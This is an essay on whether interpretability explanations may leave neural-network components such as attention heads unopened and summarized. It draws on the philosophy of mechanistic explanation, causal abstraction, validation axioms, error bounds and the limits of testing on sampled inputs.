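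Hodgkin and Huxley insisted that this success did not reveal how the permeability changes. They had a tentative mechanism in mind, in which three particles must move into place to let sodium through and a fourth can block it, so m³h is the probability that sodium can pass. But they wrote that equations of a very different form would probably have predicted the membrane's behavior equally well. The neuroscientist Michael Mauk later remarked that they could have used lookup tables for the conductances.

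Other researchers opened the box over the following decades. Bertil Hille and others proposed that ions pass through gated protein pores called channels. At the annual meetings of the Biophysical Society from 1965 to 1973, prominent scientists would ask anyone who used the word "channel" to declare that it had no mechanistic implications. In effect, they were making speakers acknowledge that the word was a filler term. Biochemists eventually isolated the proteins and worked out their sequences. In the standard account, a change in voltage turns a charged, corkscrew-shaped segment of the protein, which opens the pore.

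Craver concludes that the equations alone do not explain the action potential. Combined with what Hodgkin and Huxley knew about ions and membranes, they partially explain it, since they show how the currents produce the impulse but not why the conductances change. A fuller explanation is useful in practice because knowing the mechanism helps us work out when a regularity would change or break down, and so answer more of what the philosopher James Woodward calls "what-if-things-had-been-different questions". For example, the poison tetrodotoxin stops nerve impulses by blocking sodium channels. One can represent this in the equation by setting the sodium conductance to zero, but explaining why it is zero requires knowledge of the channels.

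The same holds for attention. Imagine a head that adds 8 to the score of the previous position and leaves every other score at 0. At position i, the weight on the previous token is then

e⁸ / (e⁸ + i − 1)

which is 0.91 at position 300 but only 0.75 at position 1,000, because softmax has to share the weight among more positions. If the content of one other token also earns a score of 8, the weight at position 300 drops to 0.48. Someone who had watched this head only on short, ordinary texts would report that it puts at least 0.9 of its attention on the previous token. The report would be true of those texts, but it would give no hint of either failure.

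A summary can still be useful as an explanation. Siegel and Craver (2023), in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, discuss a balloon that pops because someone heated it with a hair dryer. The ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature, helps explain why the balloon popped. But if someone asks why gases expand when heated, the law only restates the fact in mathematical form. Similarly, "this head attends to the previous token" helps explain how the position of "ley" comes to hold information about "urs", which the induction head needs, but it can't explain why the head attends there. Millière and Buckner's complaint about models that merely re-describe a phenomenon applies only when a summary is used to explain the behavior it summarizes.

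### How much detail is enough

Michael Strevens's theory of explanation, set out in *Depth* (2008), explicitly allows an explanation to leave parts unopened. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Strevens starts with everything that causally influenced an event and removes whatever the event would have happened without. If a rock breaks a window, most facts about the rock affect only how the glass breaks, so an explanation of why it broke can omit them. Strevens also lets an explanation presuppose some facts as a "framework". Potochnik's *Explanation and Understanding* illustrates this with a man who survives poisoning thanks to an antidote. If we ask why he survived given that he was poisoned, the poison is part of the framework and the antidote makes the difference.

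A researcher can put a head's behavior into the framework in the same way. They can take it as given that the first-layer head attends to the previous token, then use the matching and copying matrices to explain why the second-layer head finds "ley". Strevens would accept this explanation but rank it below one that also explains the first head, because an explanation that relies on a framework could always be deeper.

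Potochnik rejects this ranking and argues that frameworks improve explanations. Biologists constantly use properties such as fitness and camouflage, which very different physical arrangements can produce, and they seldom try to eliminate these properties from their explanations. If deeper explanations were always better, we would expect them to try. This argument applies only partly to interpretability, because many researchers there treat unopened attention heads as work still to be done.

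Some philosophers who favor mechanisms, including Levy and Bechtel, and Boone and Piccinini, also think that leaving out detail can be right in itself. For example, any single carcinogen in smoke accounts for only some cases of lung cancer, so "smoking" can be the better explanation of the disease in general, though it is less detailed. Similarly, if we want to know why so many transformers can continue repeated patterns, "an earlier head attends to the previous token" identifies something that many of them may share, whereas the weights of one head in one network do not.

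However, a description that covers more cases doesn't necessarily give a deeper understanding of any of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view on which learning that one species' neural circuit also occurs in many others adds nothing to our knowledge of what the original circuit depends on. On this view, finding previous-token heads in dozens of models widens the scope of the summary but doesn't deepen the explanation of any one head.

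Craver and Kaplan argued in 2020 that the details that matter in an explanation are the relevant ones, and that relevance depends on exactly what we want to explain. They were replying to critics, who often accuse mechanists of believing that more detail is always better. Siegel and Craver restate the position, saying that a model must reveal something about a system's inner mechanism to explain how the system works, but it need not reveal everything, and adding details does not automatically make it more explanatory.

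The wording of a question affects how much is relevant to its answer. Rumana (2025), in *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument*, illustrates this with the death of Socrates. The poison in his drink is enough to explain why he died rather than lived, but explaining the whole event of his death would require everything that made any difference to it. Similarly, "Why Mary rather than John?" is a narrow question about GPT-2 small's output. Explaining the full output, which has a logit for each of about 50,000 tokens, would require much more.

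The same distinction matters for an older argument by Piccinini and Craver (2011). Psychologists often explain a mental capacity by breaking it into simpler capacities without mentioning the brain. Piccinini and Craver call these functional analyses sketches of mechanisms, because they describe what happens but leave out the parts that do it. One objection uses a 1969 experiment by Saul Sternberg, in which people saw a list of numbers and then judged whether a test number had been on it. They took equally long whether it had been or not, which suggests that they checked the whole list instead of stopping at a match. Checking the whole list seems to explain the equal times fully, without mentioning neurons. Rumana accepts the objection for such narrow questions, but defends Piccinini and Craver's claim for full explanations of individual behaviors.

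Circuit explanations are partly functional analyses. They name the parts, such as head 4.11, so they locate each step in the network. But when a head has only a label, they describe what happens inside it without identifying the components that do it. Piccinini and Craver would call the explanation a sketch at that head, even if the rest of the circuit were complete.

Franklin-Hall, in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, complains that mechanists have no working rule for deciding which details an explanation requires. For example, we could divide a neuron into four chunks and explain its signal by saying that the first chunk changes the second, the second changes the third, and so on. This description is true, causal and refers to organized parts, but no biologist would accept it. Craver's tests for genuine parts don't exclude it, because scientists can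 detect and manipulate a quarter of a neuron. Mechanists also need to justify stopping at a particular level, because if looking one level down improves an explanation, looking further down should improve it again.

Both complaints also apply to neural networks. Ablating half the heads in a layer would probably change the output, so this test alone can't show that those heads form a good component. The transformer's design divides attention into heads, but a division that is convenient for engineers may not be the best one for explanation. The fact that a field usually stops at the weights also doesn't justify stopping there.

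### Conditional irrelevance as a test

Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, offers something closer to a rule, partly in response to Franklin-Hall (2016). In *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, Franklin-Hall argued that Woodward's theory favors the most detailed explanation available, since more detail always answers more what-if questions.

Let E be the thing we want to explain, X the higher-level facts that an explanation mentions, and Y the lower-level details. Y is irrelevant to E conditional on X if these conditions hold:

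- Changing X can change E.
- Changing Y can change E.
- Once we fix X, no change to Y that is compatible with that value of X changes E.

Woodward's simplest example is a pigeon that pecks at red targets. The exact shade can matter, since changing scarlet to blue stops the pecking. But once we know that the target is red, it makes no difference whether it is scarlet or crimson. Every variation compatible with X (here, the target being red) has to leave E (the pecking) unchanged, so it isn't enough to find two different mechanisms that give the same result.

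For a head in a network, write the network's output on input x as

F(x) = g(x, h(x))

where h(x) is the head's output and g is everything else. If we replace the head's weights with any others that produce the same h(x) on every input in a domain D, then F(x) also stays the same throughout D. Given what the head does on D, how it does it makes no further difference there. We can turn this into an argument for leaving the head unopened:

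1. The summary is true of the head on every input in D.
2. The head's workings affect the thing we want to explain only through the behavior that the summary describes.
3. An explanation may omit whatever makes no further difference to the thing explained, given what the explanation already includes.
4. Therefore, an explanation of that thing on D may use the summary and omit the head's workings.

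A summary of an unopened part is usually only roughly true throughout its domain, as the exceptions in Redwood's previous-token head show. Woodward allows a weaker version of the condition, in which the details are irrelevant for almost all of their possible values, or for the values most likely to occur. For example, temperature, pressure and volume predict a gas's behavior for all but a vanishingly rare set of molecular arrangements, and these exceptions are not considered a flaw in thermodynamics. The weaker version also suits claims about a network's average performance. It is less reassuring when people can search for the exceptions, as they do when they choose prompts to make language models fail.

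One condition is that the summary captures everything that matters. "Attends to the previous token" leaves out what the head copies from that token, so two heads with identical attention patterns could have very different effects. A summary of the full output vector would meet the condition, because a head influences the rest of the network only through that vector, but it would do so almost trivially and explain little. The interesting cases are those where a much shorter description is enough. In Redwood's model, for instance, three first-layer heads produce the same output however they divide their attention among copies of the current token. *Autonomy generalised*, which builds on Woodward's account, also allows for cases in which some lower-level details matter and others do not.

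Woodward argues that an explanation can omit details that make no further difference to E, because adding them would answer no further questions about E. Strevens or Craver could object that an account of the workings would still be deeper, but Woodward claims only that the shorter explanation is no worse, not that it is better. He adds that only explanations somebody can actually produce should count. Richard Feynman, for example, helped create the theory that describes electrons, but said in the 1950s that he did not understand superconductivity, because nobody had yet derived it from that theory.

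This second reply is weaker for neural networks than for physics, because we have all the weights and a computer can derive the output for any input in a fraction of a second. We still lack a compact account of how the output depends on the input across many cases. The argument for leaving a head unopened therefore has to be mainly that its workings are irrelevant, not that a more detailed derivation is impossible.

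### Ordinary text or every possible input

Woodward notes that a detail can be irrelevant to one thing and relevant to another. For example, two attention heads might both attend almost entirely to the previous token on ordinary text, but one uses position alone while the other also gives a high score to a rare string wherever it appears. Swapping one for the other would barely change the network's performance on ordinary text, so the difference between them is irrelevant to that performance. But the swap might change the network's behavior considerably on an input that contains the string. Craver makes the same point about neurons, where two possible mechanisms can produce the same normal impulses but behave differently under unusual conditions.

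For the previous-token head, then, the required detail varies with the question.

| Question | What the explanation needs from the head |
|---|---|
| Why does the network usually predict "ley" after a second "Durs" in ordinary text? | The summary, with a stated tolerance |
| Why does it do worse after certain words? | The summary and its exceptions |
| Why does the head attend to the previous token? | The workings, since the summary only repeats the question |
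| How would further training change the head? | The workings, since training acts on the weights |
| What does the network do on every possible input? | A summary that is true on every input |

Redwood's test replaced a previous-token head's attention with an idealized pattern, which gives fairly direct evidence on the first question for some small models. Craver mentions a similar method in neuroscience, "hybrid models", in which researchers insert a simulation of one part into a living system and check whether the system still behaves normally. Such tests can show that a part's workings barely matter on the inputs tried, even if nobody knows what those workings are.

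The last row of the table is a harder case. If the head attended to the previous token on every possible input, an explanation could omit its workings too, by the same argument as before. But we would need to know that the summary held on inputs nobody had tried. There are far too many possible inputs to establish this by observing more text, so the evidence would normally have to come from the weights. Even if conditional irrelevance lets us leave a part out of the finished explanation, we may still have to examine that part to justify leaving it out.

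## Conditions for putting a summary in place of a part

Suppose a researcher leaves an attention head unopened and relies on a summary of it. As before, the network is F(x) = g(x, h(x)), with h for the head and g for everything else. Let s be the summary, written as a rule that computes an output for the head. The substitution is exact on a domain D if

g(x, s(x)) = g(x, h(x)) for every x in D

The rule doesn't have to match the head in every detail, because the difference may not affect g's output. It barely did for the three first-layer heads that Redwood summarized.

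Applying this condition to a real explanation raises two difficulties. The rest of the network takes vectors as input, while summaries usually use terms such as "active" or "same name", so the researcher has to specify how to translate these terms into vectors. And when an explanation contains several summaries, the output of one becomes the input to the next, and the real part may never receive such an input.

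### Causal abstraction

The theory of causal abstraction deals with the translation. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, treat the network and the explanation as two causal models, each a set of variables with a rule for computing every variable from the others. They use one map, τ, to translate states of the network into states of the explanation, and another, ω, to translate interventions. The explanation is a correct abstraction if, for every intervention I that ω covers,

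τ(state of the network after I) = state of the explanation after ω(I)

Their worked example is a small network that looks at four shapes and decides whether the first two and the last two stand in the same relation. The answer is True if both pairs match or neither does. The proposed explanation has three steps:

- Y1 is True if the first two shapes are the same.
- Y2 is True if the last two shapes are the same.
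- The output is True if Y1 equals Y2.

Geiger and colleagues align Y1 with four neurons in the network's first hidden layer and Y2 with the other four. They then test the explanation with interchange interventions, which are activation patches whose results the explanation has to predict. For the base input pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square, the answer is False because the first pair matches and the second does not. In the source input square, pentagon, triangle, triangle, the second pair matches. The experimenter runs the network on the source, saves the values of the four neurons aligned with Y2, and pastes them into a run on the base. According to the explanation, Y1 and Y2 are now both True, so the network should switch its answer to True.

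This network does, because Geiger and colleagues chose its weights by hand to implement the explanation. There are only 81 possible inputs, so they could check every case, including all 6,561 pairs of a base and a source and all 531,441 combinations in which Y1 and Y2 come from different sources.

The explanation has no variables for the network's second hidden layer. The rule "True if Y1 equals Y2" covers everything from the first hidden layer to the output, without describing how the neurons in between compare the two values. Geiger and colleagues call this marginalization, which means deleting variables and linking what came before them directly to what came after. They also apply it to bubble sort, an algorithm that repeatedly passes through a list and swaps neighbors that are in the wrong order. Someone who does not care how a pass works can delete the individual comparisons and keep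 only the list after each pass. An unopened part is a part whose inner variables a researcher has marginalized. If the new rule is exact, the explanation still correctly predicts the effects of interventions on the remaining variables, but it makes no predictions about interventions inside the part.

Explanations of trained networks are rarely exact, so researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interchange interventions after which the network and the explanation give the same output. Geiger and colleagues treat this as one of many possible scores. Defining a score means choosing how to measure the difference between two states, which interventions to try and how often, and whether to report the average or largest difference. They suggest that, for safety reasons, an explanation may need to be perfectly faithful on some inputs, while other inputs matter less.

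Such a test can be too easy to pass if researchers are free to choose the translation. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) cites a result from *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that any explanation can be mapped onto any network if the translation need not be linear. A complicated enough translation can do the computing that the explanation attributes to the network. A researcher who summarizes a part should therefore fix a simple translation in advance and report it with the summary.

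A match under interventions also doesn't guarantee that each step of the explanation corresponds to a separate piece of the network. In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Lorenz and Tull (2026) define a stricter relation, component-level abstraction, in which every component of the explanation must match a particular arrangement of network components. This relation is closer to what we need for replacing a single part, but they leave open how often ordinary examples of abstraction satisfy it.

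### Four axioms

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, propose four conditions that one can check by running the network and the explanation on a sample of inputs. They cut the network t into components that run one after another, and the explanation into the same number of steps h₁, h₂ and so on. The notation is as follows:

- Tᵢ(x) is the network's state after component i.
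- Hᵢ(x) is the state that the explanation reaches after i steps by itself, starting from the input.
- αᵢ translates the network's state after component i into the explanation's terms.
- γᵢ translates back, from the explanation's terms into vectors.
- Rᵢ is the rest of the network after component i.

An axiom holds with error rate ε if its equation is true with probability at least 1 − ε for an input x drawn from the chosen distribution. Each equation has to hold for every i.

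| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Component equivalence | Given the network's real state before component i, step i predicts the state after it | αᵢ(Tᵢ(x)) = hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(Tᵢ₋₁(x))) |
| Prefix equivalence | The explanation, run by itself from the input, reaches the network's state after component i | αᵢ(Tᵢ(x)) = Hᵢ(x) |
| Component replaceability | Putting step i in place of component i leaves the network's output the same | t(x) = Rᵢ(γᵢ(hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(Tᵢ₋₁(x))))) |
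| Prefix replaceability | Putting steps 1 to i in place of components 1 to i leaves the network's output the same | t(x) = Rᵢ(γᵢ(Hᵢ(x))) |

The equivalence axioms compare states inside the network, while the replaceability axioms compare only final outputs. Each step of the explanation starts from a real state of the network under the component axioms, and from whatever the earlier steps produced under the prefix axioms. Palumbo and colleagues object that causal scrubbing and interchange intervention accuracy both focus on outputs, so neither directly checks that the explanation's intermediate steps match the network's.

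Because the axioms require two states to be equal, the states have to be discrete, and the researcher has to decide which differences count. This choice can determine whether the axioms hold. In a network that adds numbers modulo 113, Palumbo and colleagues found no mismatches when they treated two states as equal if they had the same effect on everything downstream. When they instead rounded a component's values to one decimal place, the equivalence axioms failed on essentially every input.

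### Decision trees in place of neurons

Palumbo and colleagues tried the axioms on a transformer they trained to solve 2-SAT problems. A 2-SAT formula is a list of two-term clauses, such as "(x₀ or x₁) and (x₁ or not x₂)". It is satisfiable if some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. The network has two blocks, each an attention layer followed by an MLP layer. It correctly classifies 99.76% of random formulas with ten clauses and up to five variables as satisfiable or unsatisfiable.

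The researchers concluded from the attention patterns that the first block is a parser, which collects the two terms of each clause at the position of the second term. They did not analyze the block's MLP layer. The second block's attention patterns were uninformative, but only 34 of the 512 hidden neurons in its MLP layer had a substantial effect on the answer, and all of them pushed it toward "satisfiable".

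Five variables can be assigned true or false in 32 ways. For each of the 34 neurons, the researchers fitted a small decision tree that uses which assignments satisfy the formula to predict whether the neuron is active. According to these trees, neuron 10 is active when the formula is true with x₀ true and the other variables false, and neuron 36 is active when one particular assignment satisfies the formula and another particular assignment does not. The last step of the explanation is an OR, which outputs "satisfiable" if any of the 34 neurons is active.

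The trees are behavioral summaries, because the researchers fitted them to the neurons' recorded activity. They also worked out how weights could make a neuron follow such a rule, but in Craver's terms this is a how-possibly model. The table gives the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for how often each axiom failed on test formulas.

| Component and its summary | Component equivalence | Prefix equivalence | Component replaceability | Prefix replaceability |
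|---|---|---|---|---|
| First block: parser | 0.004% | 0.004% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Second block up to the hidden neurons: decision trees | 18.2% | 18.2% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Output layer: OR | 0.4% | 1.3% | 0.4% | 1.3% |

The parser reproduced the network's clauses on every test formula, which in a sample this large puts the upper limit on its error rate at 0.004%. Replacing the first block with the parser still changed up to 4.2% of the answers. The translation back into vectors uses an average vector for each clause and a fixed vector at the last position, so it discards information that the second block sometimes uses. The match was perfect only because the researchers ignored the order of terms within a clause. When they counted order, the error rate was 85%.

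The trees, by contrast, got at least one of the 34 neurons wrong on about 18% of formulas, but replacing the neurons with them changed only about 1% of the answers. The researchers also tried simpler rules that list the assignments that activate a neuron and leave out all the "and not" conditions. These rules were worse at predicting the neurons, with an error rate of 31%, but better as replacements, changing only 0.3% of the answers.

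This last figure is weak evidence about the neurons because the network itself answers 0.24% of formulas incorrectly. A program that solved every formula by a completely different method would disagree with the network about 0.24% of the time, so a replacement that changes 0.3% of the answers is hard to distinguish from one that simply solves the problem. On a task with a known right answer, a summary can do well on replaceability because it is good at the task, even if it describes the neurons badly, so the equivalence figures are better evidence about the neurons.

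The replacements also work only with a favorable translation of the trees' yes-or-no outputs into neuron activations. The researchers count a neuron as active above 0.5, but set each active neuron to 2 when a tree replaces it. When they used 0.5 for both, the trees changed about 25% of the answers instead of 1%. The network sometimes answers "satisfiable" only when several moderately active neurons add up, which an OR of yes-or-no values doesn't capture.

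### How errors combine

When every summary in an explanation passes its own test, this limits how often the whole explanation can be wrong, but often only weakly. Palumbo and colleagues prove that if each component's summary disagrees with the network on at most a fraction ε of inputs, then the explanation, run by itself, disagrees with the network after i components on at most a fraction iε. On an input where every summary is right when applied to the network's real states, the first summary outputs the correct state, so the second receives the correct input and also outputs the correct state, and so on to the end. The explanation can therefore go wrong only on inputs where at least one summary is wrong, and those make up at most the sum of the separate error rates.

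If ten summaries each disagree with their components on 2% of inputs, agreement is guaranteed on only 80% of inputs. With fifty summaries, no agreement is guaranteed, because each could fail on a different 2% and together these failures would cover every input. If the failures were independent, there would be agreement on at least about 82% of inputs with ten summaries and 36% with fifty. If all the summaries failed on the same inputs, there would be agreement on at least 98% in both cases. The separate error rates do not show how much the failures overlap.

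The actual error can also be far smaller than the bound. In another experiment, Palumbo and colleagues damaged the parser's summary by replacing each clause with a random one 1% of the time. Each formula has ten clauses, so this affected almost a tenth of formulas. The component axioms for the later steps gave the same results as before, since those tests start from the network's real states. The prefix equivalence error rose from 18.2% to 21.2% at the hidden neurons, and from 1.3% to 3.2% at the output. Adding up the component error rates gives a bound of 28% at the output, but most mistakes don't change the result of the OR, because one wrong neuron doesn't matter if another correctly indicates that the formula is satisfiable.

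Adding up error rates works for the equivalence axioms. For replaceability, Palumbo and colleagues obtain a similar bound only under strong assumptions, including that every component of the network is invertible. A small example shows what can go wrong otherwise. Suppose two parts p and q both carry the same bit b, and the network outputs

p OR q

Suppose p and q both equal a bit b, and the output is p OR q. Replacing either p or q with a constant 0 leaves the output correct, but replacing both makes it always 0, which is wrong whenever b is 1. Wang and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they removed GPT-2 small's later MLP layers one at a time and then together. Comparing the internal states would expose the mistake, because p is not 0 when b is 1. To catch it with output tests, we would have to replace parts in combination, and twenty parts have about a million combinations. Palumbo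 and colleagues sketch an axiom that covers every combination but concede that nobody can check it efficiently in its current form.

An explanation can also fail by leaving out a connection. *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* (2023) gives an example in which X affects Y, Y affects Z, and X also affects Z directly. An explanation that includes only the chain from X to Y to Z can be exactly right about the effects of X on Y and of Y on Z, but wrong about the effect of X on Z. Transformers have many such direct connections because of the residual stream. A researcher could summarize two heads perfectly and still miss that the first also affects the output without going through the second.

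So far, a summary has been either right or wrong on a given input. When the states are numbers, a summary can be slightly wrong on every input, and later layers can magnify the error. Suppose that each layer's summary is within 0.01 of what the layer would produce, and that each layer at most doubles the difference between two inputs. Let u be the network's real state before some layer t, and let v be the state that the earlier summaries produced. If s is the summary of the layer, then

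|t(u) − s(v)| ≤ |t(u) − t(v)| + |t(v) − s(v)| ≤ 2|u − v| + 0.01

If each summary adds an error of at most 0.01 and each layer doubles differences in its input, then starting from an exact input, the largest possible error is 0.01 after one layer, 0.03 after two and 0.07 after three. After n layers it is 0.01 × (2ⁿ − 1), which is 10.23 for ten layers. If each layer halved differences instead, the total would never exceed 0.02. The total error therefore depends as much on how sensitive the layers are as on how accurate the summaries are.

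The term |t(v) − s(v)| compares the summary with the layer at v, the slightly wrong state, not at u. A researcher who collected data by running the intact network has measured the summary's accuracy only at states like u. The bound needs the summary to hold near those states too, at points that the network might never reach by itself. One way around this is to split the difference at s(u) instead of t(v), which gives

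|t(u) − s(v)| ≤ |t(u) − s(u)| + |s(u) − s(v)|

Now the summary only has to be accurate at real states, but it must itself be insensitive to small changes in its input. That may be easier to check, because a summary is usually a much simpler function than the layer it replaces.

Gauderis and colleagues call an explanation compositionally faithful if one can use it to reconstruct every component's behavior to within a tolerance. They argue that this necessarily recovers the behavior of the whole network. That is true if the tolerance is zero, but with a tolerance of 0.01, the ten-layer example meets their condition and still allows an output error of 10.23. A tolerance for each component also needs a limit on how much the other components can magnify an error.

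The measure of error matters as well. Researchers often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to compare a network's output probabilities with those of a simplified version. *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (2021) shows that if we simplify a model in two stages, the KL divergence can be tiny at each stage but arbitrarily large overall. Suppose one of two possible outcomes has a probability of 1% in the original model, 0.01% in the first simplification, and e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ (practically zero) in the second. The divergence is about 0.04 for the first stage and 0.10 for the second, but 9.9 from the original to the final version. The paper proposes a measure that behaves better. In one of its examples, errors of 0.2 and 0.22 combine to 0.37, less than their sum.

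### Contracts in software verification

Software engineers also have to reason about systems too large to analyze in one piece. One solution is to give each module a contract, which states an assumption about its inputs and a guarantee about its outputs. For example, the contract of a sorting routine might be that, given any finite list of numbers, it returns the same numbers in ascending order. Someone who wants to verify a search program that uses the routine can rely on the contract without reading the sorting code. This approach, called assume-guarantee reasoning, lets a specification stand in for a part in much the same way as a behavioral summary does.

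The substitution is sound if three conditions hold:

- The module's code delivers the guarantee on every input that satisfies the assumption.
- The rest of the program gives the module only inputs that satisfy the assumption.
- The proofs of these facts do not depend on each other in a circle.

Circularity is not a serious problem for a single pass through a transformer, because the layers run in a fixed order. However, a researcher who summarizes a part from observation has only seen it behave as described on a sample of inputs, and has not proved that its weights make it do so on every input in the domain. Many published summaries also do not state a domain, so they give no condition on the part's inputs that the rest of the network must satisfy.

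Even when a summary's domain is stated, someone has to show that the part's inputs stay within it. The bound on numerical errors requires this too, since each summary must hold on the states that the previous summaries produce. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) proves a statistical counterpart for models simplified in stages. The total error is at most the sum of the errors at each stage, but only if the interventions used to test one stage have the same distribution as those that the other stages generate.

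Palumbo and colleagues took the idea of translating back and forth from abstract interpretation, a method of program analysis that Geiger and colleagues describe as a special case of causal abstraction. Program analysts usually make their approximations loose enough to cover everything the program could do. They might show that a variable always stays between 0 and 10 without working out its exact value. The four axioms lack this guarantee because they allow a summary to be wrong on a small share of inputs.

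Palumbo and colleagues did, however, establish something like a contract for one part of the 2-SAT network. In the first block, the token at the end of the formula attends almost equally to all 41 positions. An exactly equal split would give each position 0.0244 of the attention. The researchers calculated from the weights that each position gets between about 0.0209 and 0.0285 for any formula in the right format. The format is the contract's assumption, the range is its guarantee, and the calculation is its proof.

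The researchers have no similar guarantee for the neurons in the second block. The obvious guarantee, that a neuron is active whenever a certain assignment satisfies the formula, does not hold. For every neuron that was highly active on average for some assignment, they found a formula that the assignment satisfies but that activates the neuron too weakly.

### Explanations that cover only some inputs

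If a summary fails on some inputs, we can narrow its domain instead of discarding it. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, start from the problem that an explanation that correctly predicts 70% of interchange interventions might be mostly right or completely misleading. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10, and asked what the network has computed by each layer. Up to layer 4, it still represents the three numbers separately, and by layer 11 only the total remains. In between, hypotheses such as "it has added the first two numbers but not the third" are only partly accurate. The hypothesis that the network takes in all three numbers and produces their sum fits perfectly at every layer, but Pîslar and colleagues call it the trivial model because it leaves the whole computation a black box.

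Their solution is to use different explanations for different inputs. They compute how well each hypothesis predicts the results of interchange interventions between every pair of inputs, then assign as many inputs as possible to hypotheses that meet a chosen level of accuracy. The remaining inputs go to the trivial model. They define the strength of the combined explanation as the share of inputs that get a nontrivial explanation. Requiring more accuracy generally lowers the strength, but combining hypotheses makes this trade-off less severe.

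They also fine-tuned GPT-2 small on logical expressions such as "not (not X and Y)", with 64 possible inputs, and examined layer 10. When they required perfect accuracy, no single hypothesis in one comparison covered more than half the inputs, while a combination covered 75%. Another combination covered 88%. When they required only 80% accuracy, every hypothesis covered all the inputs, alone or combined. A researcher who required only 80% accuracy would therefore have had no reason to prefer one hypothesis to another, and would not have known that each failed on many inputs.

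Unlike a single average score, a combined explanation shows which inputs it leaves unexplained. But Pîslar and colleagues choose the groups after seeing how the hypotheses perform on them, and they test each hypothesis only on swaps between inputs in the same group. Each group is just a list of inputs, which is enough for a task with 64 or 1,000 possible inputs. Applying such an explanation to ordinary text would require a rule for assigning new inputs to groups, which the method does not provide.

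## What tests on sampled inputs leave unknown

Most summaries of unopened parts rest on a sample. Researchers run the network on some inputs, compare the part with its summary, and generalize to a domain far too large to check. If the summary fails on a fraction p of that domain, the chance that n independent inputs show no failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If the failure rate is 0.03%, the chance of seeing no failures in 10,000 trials is about 5%. A researcher who sees none in 10,000 trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.03%. As a rule of thumb, the limit is 3/n for n trials with no failures. A single failure in 10,000 trials would raise the limit to about 0.047%.

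A failure rate of 0.03% would still mean 300,000 failures in a billion uses. Lowering the upper limit on the rate to one in a billion would take about three billion trials without a failure. An attention head acts at every token, so uses add up quickly. If failures were independent, a rate of 0.03% per token would put at least one failure in about 26% of 1,000-token texts.

Real test inputs are often not independent. Ten thousand token positions from twenty documents count as fewer than 10,000 independent trials, since whatever causes a head to behave unexpectedly in one sentence may recur throughout the document. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) combined 1,000 prompts with 1,000 replacement prompts to get a million results, but suggested counting these as only 1,000 independent samples when calculating how reliable their estimates were.

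The calculation also holds only if future inputs come from the same source as the test inputs. Even if a sample contains no failures, they could still occur on three kinds of input: rare inputs within the domain, inputs from a different domain, and inputs that somebody chooses to cause a failure. The 3/n limit bounds how common the rare failures can be, but not how bad they are, and it doesn't apply to the other two kinds of input.

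### Rare inputs within the domain

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso looked for the inputs on which three published circuits differ most from the full model. The first circuit completes the sentence about Mary and John, the second completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73, and the third predicts the next parameter in a Python function's documentation. For each pair of prompts, they ran the circuit on one prompt and replaced the activations outside the circuit with those from the other prompt. They measured the KL divergence between the circuit's output and the full model's, which is zero if the two outputs are identical.

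For the Mary-and-John circuit, the average divergence was 5.15, but one pair in 10,000 exceeded 12.25 and the worst reached 14.64. Many of the worst cases involved a romantic object, "kiss" or "necklace". The researchers suspect that parts outside the circuit are usually inactive but become active in such contexts. The circuit for years did better, with a worst divergence of 5.31, and its most likely answer matched the model's even in the ten worst cases.

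Part of the divergence may come from the test itself. In the original dataset, the two prompts in a pair differed only in their names, while the new test also mixed objects and places. The dataset has eight equally likely objects, so about a quarter of its prompts mention one of the two romantic ones. An average can therefore hide a weakness that affects a common kind of input.

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) argues that extreme scores on single inputs often result from how researchers define the score. A common measure divides the circuit's effect on an input by the full model's effect. If the model's effect is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.05, the circuit is off by 400%, even though the difference is only 0.04. This is a good reason to distrust extreme ratios, but KL divergence is not such a ratio, so the objection does not account for the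 results on the romantic prompts.

Researchers can report more than the average error. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that 1,049 independent samples are enough to find, with 95% confidence, a level of error that at least 99% of inputs stay below. Covering 99.9% of inputs with 99.9% confidence takes 31,236 samples. No sample of this kind limits the error on the worst input.

### A changed domain

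*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) was an early warning that a neuron's apparent role in one kind of text may not carry over to another. The researchers looked at the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT, a language model released in 2018. On questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 seemed to respond to questions about the meaning of songs. On Wikipedia passages, its top sentences began with dates and described historical events. In novels, they described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. The researchers found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four datasets.

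Random directions in BERT's activity, which we wouldn't expect to mean anything, gave patterns 82% of the time, compared with 80% for neurons. This is partly because BERT places similar sentences close together, so the ten sentences furthest along any direction tend to resemble each other. The resemblance changes with the dataset, partly because BERT places the four datasets in different regions.

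Bolukbasi and colleagues recommended testing on several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) drew the prompts for each neuron from at least two parts of a mixed collection of text, and argued that behavior is more meaningful when it is consistent across them. It acknowledged that a neuron whose strongest activations all come from one kind of text could still be misleading. It did not examine what neurons do at lower activations.

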